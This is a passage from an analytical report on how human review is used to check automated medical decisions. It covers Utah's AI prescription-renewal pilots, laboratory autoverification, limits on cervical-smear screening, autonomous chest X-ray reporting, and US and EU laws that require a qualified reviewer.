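| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

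Published accounts differ on how much of the AI's work physicians review. Medical Economics reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the AI works alone in that class. Nonalgorithmic also counts reviews by drug class, but adds 1,000 later reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample.

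The signed agreement counts patients across the whole system, not separately for each medicine, and requires physicians to review every decision in phase two. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also refers to the first 250 patients. The signed text sets out Doctronic's original obligations, but the director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the practice may have become stricter.

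The list has nine classes of medicine, so counting by class would mean 2,250 reviews before release and 9,000 afterwards, instead of reviews for 250 patients and then 1,000.

The reviewing physicians must hold a Utah licence. They are Doctronic employees or contractors, so they are paid by a company with an interest in the AI passing their review. The agreement names the measures for each phase but doesn't say how often the AI and the physicians must agree before the AI can move to the next phase.

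### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess dose, side effects and possible interactions at every refill, and that patients who skip this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

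The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision in phase one. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before phase two. They invited the board to look at the data with them.

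The reply is reasonable about phase one but does not address the later phases, in which the AI acts first. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June, urging it to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

### What a clean record would prove

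Suppose physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases. The usual upper bound on the true error rate is the rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* cases would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n***

For 250 cases this is 3/250, or about 1.2%, and for the 1,250 cases in phases one and two combined it is about 0.24%. At those rates, 100,000 renewals would include up to 1,200 and 240 serious errors, respectively.

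The formula assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If their detection rate is *d*, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound, reviewers catch all errors | Upper bound, reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.8% |

Pooling all the medicines can also hide a high error rate in one class. The first 250 patients might include only five who take a blood thinner. Five error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for blood thinners, even if the rate for the whole group looks reassuring. This is the best argument for counting each class separately, which is how some published accounts describe the count.

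### Agreement of 91%, then 97%

The state has published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The table shows the published percentages as cases per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | First physician's view | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5 |
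| Renew | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 6.5 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals. Doctronic's better-known figure is 97%, which, according to Fierce Healthcare, is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, not the 91% already approved, so the second review could only raise the figure.

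The results sheet attributes the gap to ordinary disagreement between doctors, which probably explains only part of it. If that were the whole explanation, the second physician should have objected in about 9% of the cases the first had objected to, the same rate as the first physician's overall. The published figures imply about a third. The second physician may have been more suspicious of cases a colleague had already questioned, but some of the objections were probably sound.

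Even an honest agreement rate is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI missed a new kidney problem, they could easily have approved the same mistake. They may also have shown automation bias, since they could see the AI's recommendation.

A careless reviewer also makes the AI look more accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewals are wrong and reviewers never object to a correct one. A reviewer who signs everything unread will agree with the AI 100% of the time, one who catches 30% of the errors will agree 99.4% of the time, and one who catches 90% will agree 98.2% of the time.

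The state could measure the error rate by running invented patients with known problems through the system, or by having physicians decide on each renewal from the patient's full record before seeing the AI's answer.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, since physicians found 31% of the escalations overly cautious. That would help patients whose requests the AI escalated unnecessarily, but it would also change the threshold for escalation, so the earlier agreement figures would no longer apply to the system in use.

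### 2,317 requests by September

On 22 October 2026, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public radio station KUER published newer data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. It also reports that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety on 13 renewals. Doctronic says its results show 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

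Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI had recommended renewal earlier in the year. The 72% may count only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the 2,317 may include people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list. That explanation is a guess, but the service has helped far fewer people than the number of requests suggests.

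If the AI completed the 13 disputed renewals, they make up at least 2.2% of all the renewals it completed. They may also be the company's own figure expressed as a count, because 13 is 3% of about 430. A disputed renewal is not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written about three months after the launch, reports that the company rated its disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk".

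The absence of adverse events is weak evidence that the AI is safe on its own. The pilot was still in phase one in July, so for at least the first six months a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Even without physician review, finding no adverse events in fewer than 600 cases would not rule out an adverse event rate of 0.5%.

The 2.2% matters more in phase three. If the AI sent out 10,000 renewals and two physicians would have objected to 2.2% of them, patients would receive 220 disputed renewals. A 5–10% sample would include 11 to 22 of those, and reviewers would see them only after the patients had the medicine.

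The state is now reviewing the company's figures with the help of 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. If two volunteers spent ten minutes each on every one of 600 renewals, the work would take a manageable 20 hours per volunteer. The information they can see matters more than whether they are paid, because if they read only the chatbot's transcripts, they will miss whatever the chatbot failed to ask.

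### Data the system does not see

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a critique published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, centres on that limitation. Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues note that nothing in the public materials shows the system can see a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. They conclude, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

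The state's own policy memo supports much of this. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled. A full health record also shows kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, and discharge summaries, which may record that a hospital stopped the medicine. Suppose a hospital takes a patient off a blood pressure drug because of failing kidneys, but the old prescription stays active. The label and the pharmacy record will still match, and no escalation rule will apply unless the patient mentions the change.

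Physicians objected to 9% of the AI's renewals because they wanted information it had not collected, which suggests that this is a practical problem. Some of that information has to be measured. For example, a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, but Doctronic can't (comment in Drug Topics, 2026).

The memo recommends requiring Doctronic to suggest retrieving the patient's health record or booking a free telehealth visit, and to note the patient's reason for declining. It also considers requiring access to the record, but the office argues that this would add little safety because the list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. But the memo proposes new conditions for several medicines that were still on the list.

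| Medicine | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart rhythm drugs | Removal from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding at each refill, current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
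| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

These rules are sensible because they hold a renewal until a specific missing fact is available. They also look incomplete, because the memo doesn't name ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots, or several other diuretics, all of which are on the original list.

### The case for easier renewals

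A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. According to the memo, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memo also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including cost, so faster renewals could solve only part of it.

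Doctors' usual review of renewals is also less careful than the medical board's letter implies. According to the memo, covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests, although national data are limited. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects and interactions may well be more thorough than a tired doctor with 40 requests.

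This is a good argument for letting the pilot run, but a weaker one for ending review. The memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while up-to-date records matter most in long-term treatment. The state also wrote in its three-month update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

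Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that his patients' circumstances have often changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The convenience of a quick renewal is probably worth the small risk for an allergy tablet, but a recent kidney test and a conversation about bleeding seem worth the delay for a blood thinner.

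### Responsibility for a wrong renewal

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows whom to blame. Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties to an automated renewal: the company that built the system, a doctor it hired to check some earlier requests, the pharmacy, the state office that allowed the pilot, and the patient, who accepted the terms of service.

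The agreement adds to the confusion by allowing each renewal to name a Doctronic doctor as prescriber. The state promises not to discipline doctors for lending their names in reliance on the AI. This goes further than nominal review, since the doctor need not look at the case. The protection covers only doctors who don't deal directly with the patient or another clinician. That makes some legal sense, because a doctor who calls the patient is practising ordinary medicine, but it gives a worried prescriber a reason not to call.

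Harmed patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service could still limit that right. In its May memo, the state objected to a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At $4 per renewal, six months of fees would exceed $200 only if a patient had more than 50 renewals. The state asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and to lift the cap for renewals. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that cap damages and require individual arbitration.

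Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided whether a company in this position bears a doctor's responsibility. She considers most of the listed medicines low-risk but warns that approving one use tends to lead quickly to a much larger role for AI.

### Legion Health's stricter rules

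Utah has since approved a second renewal service, from Legion Health, for psychiatric medicines only. The Utah Department of Commerce has published a summary of the service's terms.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 192, for many conditions | Maintenance psychiatric medicines; no benzodiazepines or antipsychotics |
| Reasons to escalate | Complexity, conflicting information, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, or a request from the patient |
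| Review before sending | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to advance | Not stated | Above 98%, then above 99% |

Legion's reasons to escalate are specific enough to test. An evaluator can invent a pregnant patient and see whether the AI stops, but can't test "complexity" this way without knowing the threshold. Doctronic's list also includes antidepressants such as sertraline, so two Utahns on the same medicine can face different escalation rules depending on which company they choose. Legion relies heavily on what patients tell it, and someone who is becoming manic may not recognise the signs.

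The pass marks are also an improvement. To exceed 98%, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass that test only about 13% of the time. Doctronic would have failed it by either published figure, 91% or 97%, although the two companies may not count disagreements in the same way. But a pass mark based on agreement is easier to meet when reviewers miss errors. In the earlier example with 20 wrong renewals in 1,000, the AI would pass the 99% mark with the reviewer who caught 30% of the errors but fail with the one who caught 90%.

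### The October expansion

In October 2026, Utah expanded beyond renewals with new pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names four companies in the programme (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reports that two of the state's health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

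The acne pilot allows an AI to issue a first prescription, which no state had authorised before, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Doctors must still review every case. This is sensible because a first prescription depends on the AI's own assessment of the patient, while a renewal continues a clinician's earlier decision.

The Doctronic pilot's biggest weakness is that the company's own physicians supplied the evidence. Outside evaluators could correct this. The state has also raised its reporting standards. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should publish the results that triggered each change of phase and compare how often the AI disagrees with doctors to how often doctors disagree with each other. That comparison would show whether 91% agreement is low for this kind of decision, but measuring the error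 rate would still require evaluators who can see the patient's full record.

Doctronic's agreement was due to expire in late October 2026 but could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests that the state extended it.

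## Laboratory results and X-ray reports released without a reader

Hospital laboratories have released some results without human review for more than 20 years, whereas Utah has less than a year of data on AI prescription renewals. For example, an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, software checks the result, and the result can reach the patient's record before anyone has seen it. Laboratories call this autoverification. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019), a guideline from a standards body, says that each laboratory's own medical staff must set, document and test the software's rules. It warns that ready-made rules from a vendor can be dangerous if the staff don't understand how local instruments and patients differ.

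### From the analyser to the record

The university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, introduced autoverification in 2023. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the checks, which work roughly like this:

1. **Instrument.** The analyser must have passed its quality control and reported no fault, such as a clot in the sample.
2. **Sample.** The blood must be fit to test. Burst red cells, for example, distort some results.
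3. **Range.** The value must lie within limits that the laboratory has chosen for automatic release.
4. **Previous result.** The value must not differ too much from the patient's last one. Laboratories call this a delta check.
5. **Related results.** Values from the same patient must fit together. One form of bilirubin, for instance, can't exceed the total.
6. **Critical value.** If the result suggests immediate danger, staff call the clinician and then release it by hand.

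A result that breaks any one rule goes to a specialist, who also sees which rule it broke.

For the delta check, the hospital calculates how large a change could be chance. If *A* is the analyser's own variation and *B* is the normal variation within one person, both in percent, then:

**largest change allowed = 1.96 × √2 × √(*A*² + *B*²)**

For potassium this comes to 14.4%. A patient whose potassium has not really changed should exceed the limit about one time in 20.

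### A potassium result of 5.8

In this made-up example, a patient's potassium is 5.8 mmol/L, up from 4.3 two weeks earlier. Very high potassium can stop the heart, so a false result and a missed one are both dangerous. The table applies the rules in *Autoverification on Abbott Chemistry Analyzer* (2019), the written procedure of Beaumont Laboratory, an American hospital laboratory.

| Check | When the software holds the result | This patient | Outcome |
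|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The analyser reports a fault | No fault | Pass |
| Burst red cells | Index above 50 | 20 | Pass |
| Range | Below 2.7 or above 6.1 | 5.8 | Pass |
| Previous result | Change of more than 1.0 within 30 days | Up by 1.5 | Hold |
| Contamination | Potassium above 7.0 with calcium below 5.0 | 5.8 and 9.4 | Pass |
| Critical value | The software flags the result as critical | No flag | Pass |

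The patient may have failing kidneys, or the tube may contain someone else's blood. The rule can't distinguish between the two, and both need a person's attention. A technician can check the label, run the sample again or ask for a new one.

Burst red cells in the sample could have produced the same rise. *A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples* calculates that if only 1% of the red cells burst, the potassium they release adds about 1.5 mmol/L. The laboratory therefore checks the sample for burst cells as well as checking the potassium result.

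Without a result for this patient from the past 30 days, the 5.8 would have gone straight to the record. Autoverification can therefore release a wrong value if the value is plausible and nothing contradicts it.

Laboratories also set different limits. If the new result had been 5.0, Beaumont would have released it, because a rise of 0.7 is within its limit, but Çanakkale would have held it, because the rise is 16%.

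### Release rates from 21% to 99.5%

In Çanakkale, the software released 71% of results but only 21% of tubes, because a tube counts as released only if every result from it passes. Çinpolat cites a calculation that a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range. Despite the low share of tubes released, the typical emergency result arrived after 41 minutes instead of 47, and the typical routine result after 68 minutes instead of 80.

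Other laboratories report higher release rates. Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, applied three sets of limits to about two million past results at another Turkish hospital. The rules would have released 77% to 85% of all results, but only 64% to 68% of potassium results. For blood-clotting tests, *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports a release rate of 79% of samples.

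The highest autoverification rate comes from the University of Iowa, where it rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014, *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*). Marquardt and colleagues consider 50% acceptable for a laboratory that is just starting and more than 95% possible with good rules.

A high rate of automatic release does not show that the rules are safe, and part of the difference in rates comes from policy. Iowa's software releases many critical values automatically, while Çanakkale's holds all of them for a person to review. The reviewer may catch a false alarm, but holding the result takes time, and a patient with a truly dangerous potassium level needs treatment quickly.

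Human reviewers also disagree about which results to release, so whether a patient's result goes out or waits can depend on who is on duty. Ünlü Gül and colleagues had seven staff members, from technicians to medical biochemists, separately review 328 patient reports, of which the software had released 255 and held 73. One reviewer would have held 6 of the released reports, and another would have held 45. Of the 73 held reports, the reviewers would have released between 23 and 48. Nobody established which decisions were right, so these figures are not error rates for the reviewers or the software.

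### Testing the rules, and testing them again

Çanakkale spent about six months testing its rules. Staff first entered invented results just inside and just outside each limit, then ran difficult real samples, such as blood with burst red cells. The software then displayed its decision beside each of about 1.3 million live results, while people still made the actual decisions.

During the live stage, human reviewers noticed a problem that the invented results had not revealed. The limits for electrolytes such as potassium were slightly wider than the normal range, and small disturbances in the laboratory's voltage or water were shifting some results without triggering any rule. The laboratory narrowed the limits. However, it did not compare human and automatic decisions for every sample, so Çinpolat could not calculate how often the software released a result it should have held.

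Rules that have passed testing can still fail later. Titus (2022) describes a case at the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which tests about 8,000 samples a day. After the laboratory replaced some equipment, a technician noticed that the software had released a result from a sample with burst red cells. The new instrument sent a different warning message from the old one, and the software did not recognise it for three of the tests. Simulated results would not have revealed this, because the fault lay in the connection to the real instrument. Darci Block, the laboratory's co-director, said the laboratory should have run more patient samples through the whole system.

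Beaumont rechecks its rules every year, using results that should pass and results that should fail at both ends of each range. It repeats some of the tests after software updates. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires a new validation whenever a change could affect the rules. Since 2021 it has also required laboratories to keep a record of the current rules (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021, *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*).

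### A daily limit for people who read smears

A reader checks a cervical smear by searching a slide of cells under a microscope, because the test gives no number to compare with a reference range. A few abnormal cells may be the only sign of an early cancer, so US rules regulate the reader.

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, limit each person to examining 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, or at least 4.8 minutes each on average, so someone who reads slides for only four hours may examine up to 50.

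Laboratories may not treat the 100-slide maximum as a target. A supervisor must set each reader's limit based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. In August, New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed standards with a lower maximum of 80 cervical slides.

The laboratory must also have a senior or experienced colleague reread at least 10% of the cases a reader called negative, including some from patients at higher risk. It can't report those cases until the second reading is complete. Utah's plan for AI renewals samples a similar share, but only after release.

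Rescreening directly protects only a few patients. If a reader calls 1,000 slides negative and five are actually abnormal, a random 10% sample will include an average of 0.5 abnormal slides. The main value of rescreening is showing, over time, which readers miss too many abnormal slides.

When a patient turns out to have cancer or a severe precancerous change, the laboratory must also reread all of her negative slides from the past five years that it still has. This rereading finds missed abnormalities that a random sample probably would not. If the laboratory finds a significant mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report.

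### Ten slides a year

Each reader also takes an annual test. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives readers two hours for ten slides and sets the pass mark at 90%.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Fails the first test | A second ten-slide test within 45 days |
| Fails the second test | Training in the area of failure, and a colleague rereads all of the reader's cervical slides until the reader passes a 20-slide test |
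| Fails the third test | The reader stops at once, and must complete 35 hours of formal education and pass a 20-slide test before starting again |

A laboratory that ignores these steps can lose its permission to examine cervical smears.

A test of ten slides is imprecise. If every slide counted equally, a reader who is right 80% of the time would pass 38% of the time, and one who is right 95% of the time would fail 9% of the time. The response to failure partly makes up for this, because it starts with a retest and protects patients before removing the reader.

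A hospital could similarly test doctors who sign AI drafts by giving them old drafts with planted errors. A doctor who failed twice could go on seeing patients as usual, but a colleague would reread the AI drafts the doctor signed until the doctor passed.

### Devices that choose what the reader sees

Machines can do part of the search. AccessGUDID's *BD FocalPoint*, an entry in the US device database, describes a system that photographs each slide and classifies it automatically. With this kind of classification, laboratories can report the lowest-ranked slides as normal without a human reading them, up to a share set in the device's approval.

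A related system, FocalPoint GS, still uses a reader. According to CLIAC (2012), a federal advisory committee on laboratories, the device picks ten areas of each slide for the reader to examine. The reader can stop if all ten look normal, but has to examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. The device also selects slides for quality control.

CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a slide counts as half a slide toward the daily limit if the reader examines only the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full reading follows. A reader who saw nothing abnormal all day could therefore examine 200 slides, at 2.4 minutes each.

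Even a careful reader can miss an abnormal cell that lies outside the ten areas. The newer Genius system shows a gallery of suspicious objects next to an image of the whole sample, according to the FDA, so the reader can look beyond the AI's selection. Busy readers may not do so, given how often breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that an AI had left unmarked.

### Chest X-rays that look normal

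AI that reports normal chest X-rays goes further, because no radiologist looks at the image. The software estimates how likely an X-ray is to show something abnormal and issues an automatic report only if that likelihood is below a threshold. The hospital sets the threshold so low that only the most clearly normal images qualify, and a radiologist reads the rest.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which AI, with thresholds set for autonomous reporting, flagged more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. The table applies those figures to 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 (20%) are abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays with disease at 1% to 20%, so the table uses the top of that range.

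| | AI clears 28% of normal X-rays | AI clears 67% of normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays reported automatically | 224 | 536 |
| Abnormal X-rays reported as normal (at 99%) | 2 | 2 |
| X-rays left for radiologists | 774 | 462 |

The two missed X-rays may show a minor finding or an early cancer, and the percentages don't indicate which. Studies also differ on whether an X-ray with harmless signs of age or old disease counts as "normal", which changes how many X-rays the AI can clear.

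A correct report can also mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend the scan, but software that analyzes only the image cannot.

Hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, and they lose that check when no radiologist has read the X-ray. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random selection of the cleared images. At the rates in the table, radiologists would have to read 113 to 269 of these images to expect to find one miss.

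Laws on whether software may report medical images on its own vary by country. In the European Union, Oxipit received the first certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that Vara's certification in September 2026 allows its software to do the same for normal breast-screening images in 32 European countries. Such reports remain illegal in the United Kingdom because radiation rules require a human to sign off the final report.

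Recent US decisions concern tools with more limited roles. In September, the FDA cleared software that helps detect and locate abnormalities on chest X-rays (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). In June, it gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). That status can speed up the agency's review but does not authorise the product.

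Certification does not show how patients fare. The review by Nash and colleagues covers studies of accuracy and gives no results from hospitals that already release normal reports unread, so it is still unknown how many cancers are missed or found sooner in routine use. Patients also seem wary. In a survey the review cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported AI that works alone.

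### A number, a slide and a paragraph

A potassium result can be wrong in fairly few ways, and a laboratory can write a rule for most of them. The laboratory can compare the result with a normal range and often with the patient's earlier value, and it usually has some blood left to test again. A slide has no normal range, but experts can agree on its diagnosis in advance, which makes a ten-slide test possible. An X-ray report that reads only "normal" contains a single claim, which a radiologist can check against the image.

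Free text often doesn't even have a reliable correct answer to compare it with. In a test of *CXR-LLaVA*, a model that writes full X-ray reports, radiologists judged 33 of 150 AI reports unacceptable, along with 18 of the 150 reference reports that the researchers were using as the correct answers. The model is far behind current ones, but the number of rejected reference reports doesn't depend on the model.

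Longer discharge documents are harder to clear because, as with a tube that has many tests, one dangerous statement is enough to hold the whole document. If a gate cleared each statement 95% of the time and the statements were independent, it would clear only 36% of documents with 20 statements. A single grade for the whole document, such as MedVAL's lowest risk level, avoids this compounding but depends on a model's judgement, whereas a laboratory uses a measured limit.

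Ordinary software can check some parts of a document the way it checks laboratory values. It can compare a dose in the draft with the medicine list, or check that a recorded allergy appears, and hold the draft if either check fails. It can't check in the same way whether the draft explains why the dose changed.

The laboratories' testing methods carry over to AI-generated content better than their rules. A hospital can run a new gate in the background, try it on invented cases at each threshold, and retest it after each update. The Mayo Clinic's experience suggests that the connections between systems need testing as much as the gate does.

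### When readers are scarce

Limiting how many slides each reader may read in a day can delay diagnosis. A laboratory that receives 1,000 slides a day needs at least ten readers if each may read 100, but 12.5 if each may read 80. With only ten readers at the lower limit, 200 slides a day go unread, and after 20 working days 4,000 are waiting. The lower limit may give readers time to catch cancers they would otherwise miss, but other patients' cancers may grow while their slides wait to be read.

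Britain already has such a queue for X-rays. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall in radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. A strict daily limit would lengthen the queue unless something else reduced the work. The backlog is the best argument for automatic reports on normal images, since missing two abnormalities per 1,000 X-rays may do less harm than making everyone wait a month.

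Lowering the slide limit does not guarantee careful reading, either. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to the federal committee, Gill (2012) argued that almost any reduction would be an improvement but that changing the number alone would not be enough.

Automatic release also leaves radiologists with a larger share of abnormal X-rays, which take longer to read. Suppose half of a radiologist's X-rays are normal and take one minute each, while the abnormal ones take four. A list of 100 then takes 250 minutes. If AI reports half of the normal ones, two thirds of the remaining X-rays are abnormal, and a list of 100 takes 300 minutes. Nash and colleagues warn that such a list could tire radiologists and weaken their sense of what normal looks like, and they suggest leaving some normal images in it. A daily limit on the number of X-rays set before the AI was introduced would probably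 be too high afterwards.

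## Laws that require a qualified reviewer

Most laws on AI-written clinical content require only that a licensed person review it. They rarely define "review", and none of the laws below requires a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. By comparison, American rules for cervical smears limit how many slides a reader may examine and require each reader to take a test every year.

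### A label that disappears after review

California's AB 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. According to AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, an archived copy of the law, they must disclose in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The disclosure must appear at the start of a letter and throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, so the reply that rescheduled the patient with chest pain for Tuesday would probably need no disclosure.

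The duty to label an AI-generated message doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among the amendments that legislators made to the bill before passing it. The exemption makes some sense, because a message that a clinician has properly checked is no longer the work of AI alone. But the law doesn't define a review or require the reviewer to open the patient's chart. In the Baltimore–Washington simulation, licensed physicians left about two thirds of the flawed drafts uncorrected. If they had read each draft, none of those messages would have needed a label, and patients would have had no warning to double-check the advice.

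The law also defines a provider broadly, as anyone licensed or certified under the part of California's code that covers the healing arts. That part includes physicians, nurses and pharmacists, but also dentists and veterinarians. Only other laws prevent veterinarians from advising human patients.

State licensing authorities can act against hospitals and clinics that break the rule, and the medical boards can act against physicians. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the disclosure duty as existing law.

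### Texas and Illinois

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they stay within the scope of their licence and review every record created with AI. They must also tell their patients about the AI, even when they have reviewed the records.

The review must be consistent with record-keeping standards developed by the Texas Medical Board. The Texas Legislature's analysis of an earlier version described a stricter duty to review the records to ensure that the data was accurate. Under the final wording, the strictness of the duty depends on the board's standards, which could be demanding or lax. The duty also applies only to practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, so a doctor whose AI scribe only writes up the visit may not be covered.

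The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. Regulators can suspend or revoke a licence under this law, but only after three violations.

Illinois goes further for therapy. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, sorts AI uses into roughly three groups:

- **Allowed with a professional's full responsibility:** scheduling, billing and keeping therapy notes. If the AI records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count.
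- **Allowed only after review and approval:** therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans.
- **Banned:** independent therapeutic decisions, direct therapeutic communication with clients, and detecting emotions or mental states.

No reviewer can authorise AI for the banned uses. This is clearer than asking a therapist to supervise a chatbot that may be talking to 50 people at once. But the text leaves a gap, because a therapist who approves each AI-written message before sending it could argue that the AI is not communicating directly with the client.

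The law names the professionals who can give approval, including psychologists, social workers and counsellors. Its catch-all category for other professionals excludes physicians, so it is unclear how the law applies to psychiatrists. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Like California's law, it does not define "review".

### Competence, training and authority in Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing credible review, but the relevant articles do not yet apply to medical devices. Article 14 requires the company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

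These duties cover information, skill and power, three of the four conditions for credible review. The fourth, time, is only implied, as part of "support". Neither article sets a minimum detection rate.

The Act counts medical AI as high-risk mainly when it is a device that an outside body must assess, or when it performs certain listed tasks such as emergency triage. An AI scribe that only drafts notes would usually not count as high-risk.

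The duties were due to apply to the listed tasks in August 2026 and to medical devices in August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission had also proposed, in December 2025, that the articles no longer apply directly to medical devices. A hospital can use the two articles as a good checklist now, but they may not bind its suppliers later.

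### When review keeps a product unregulated

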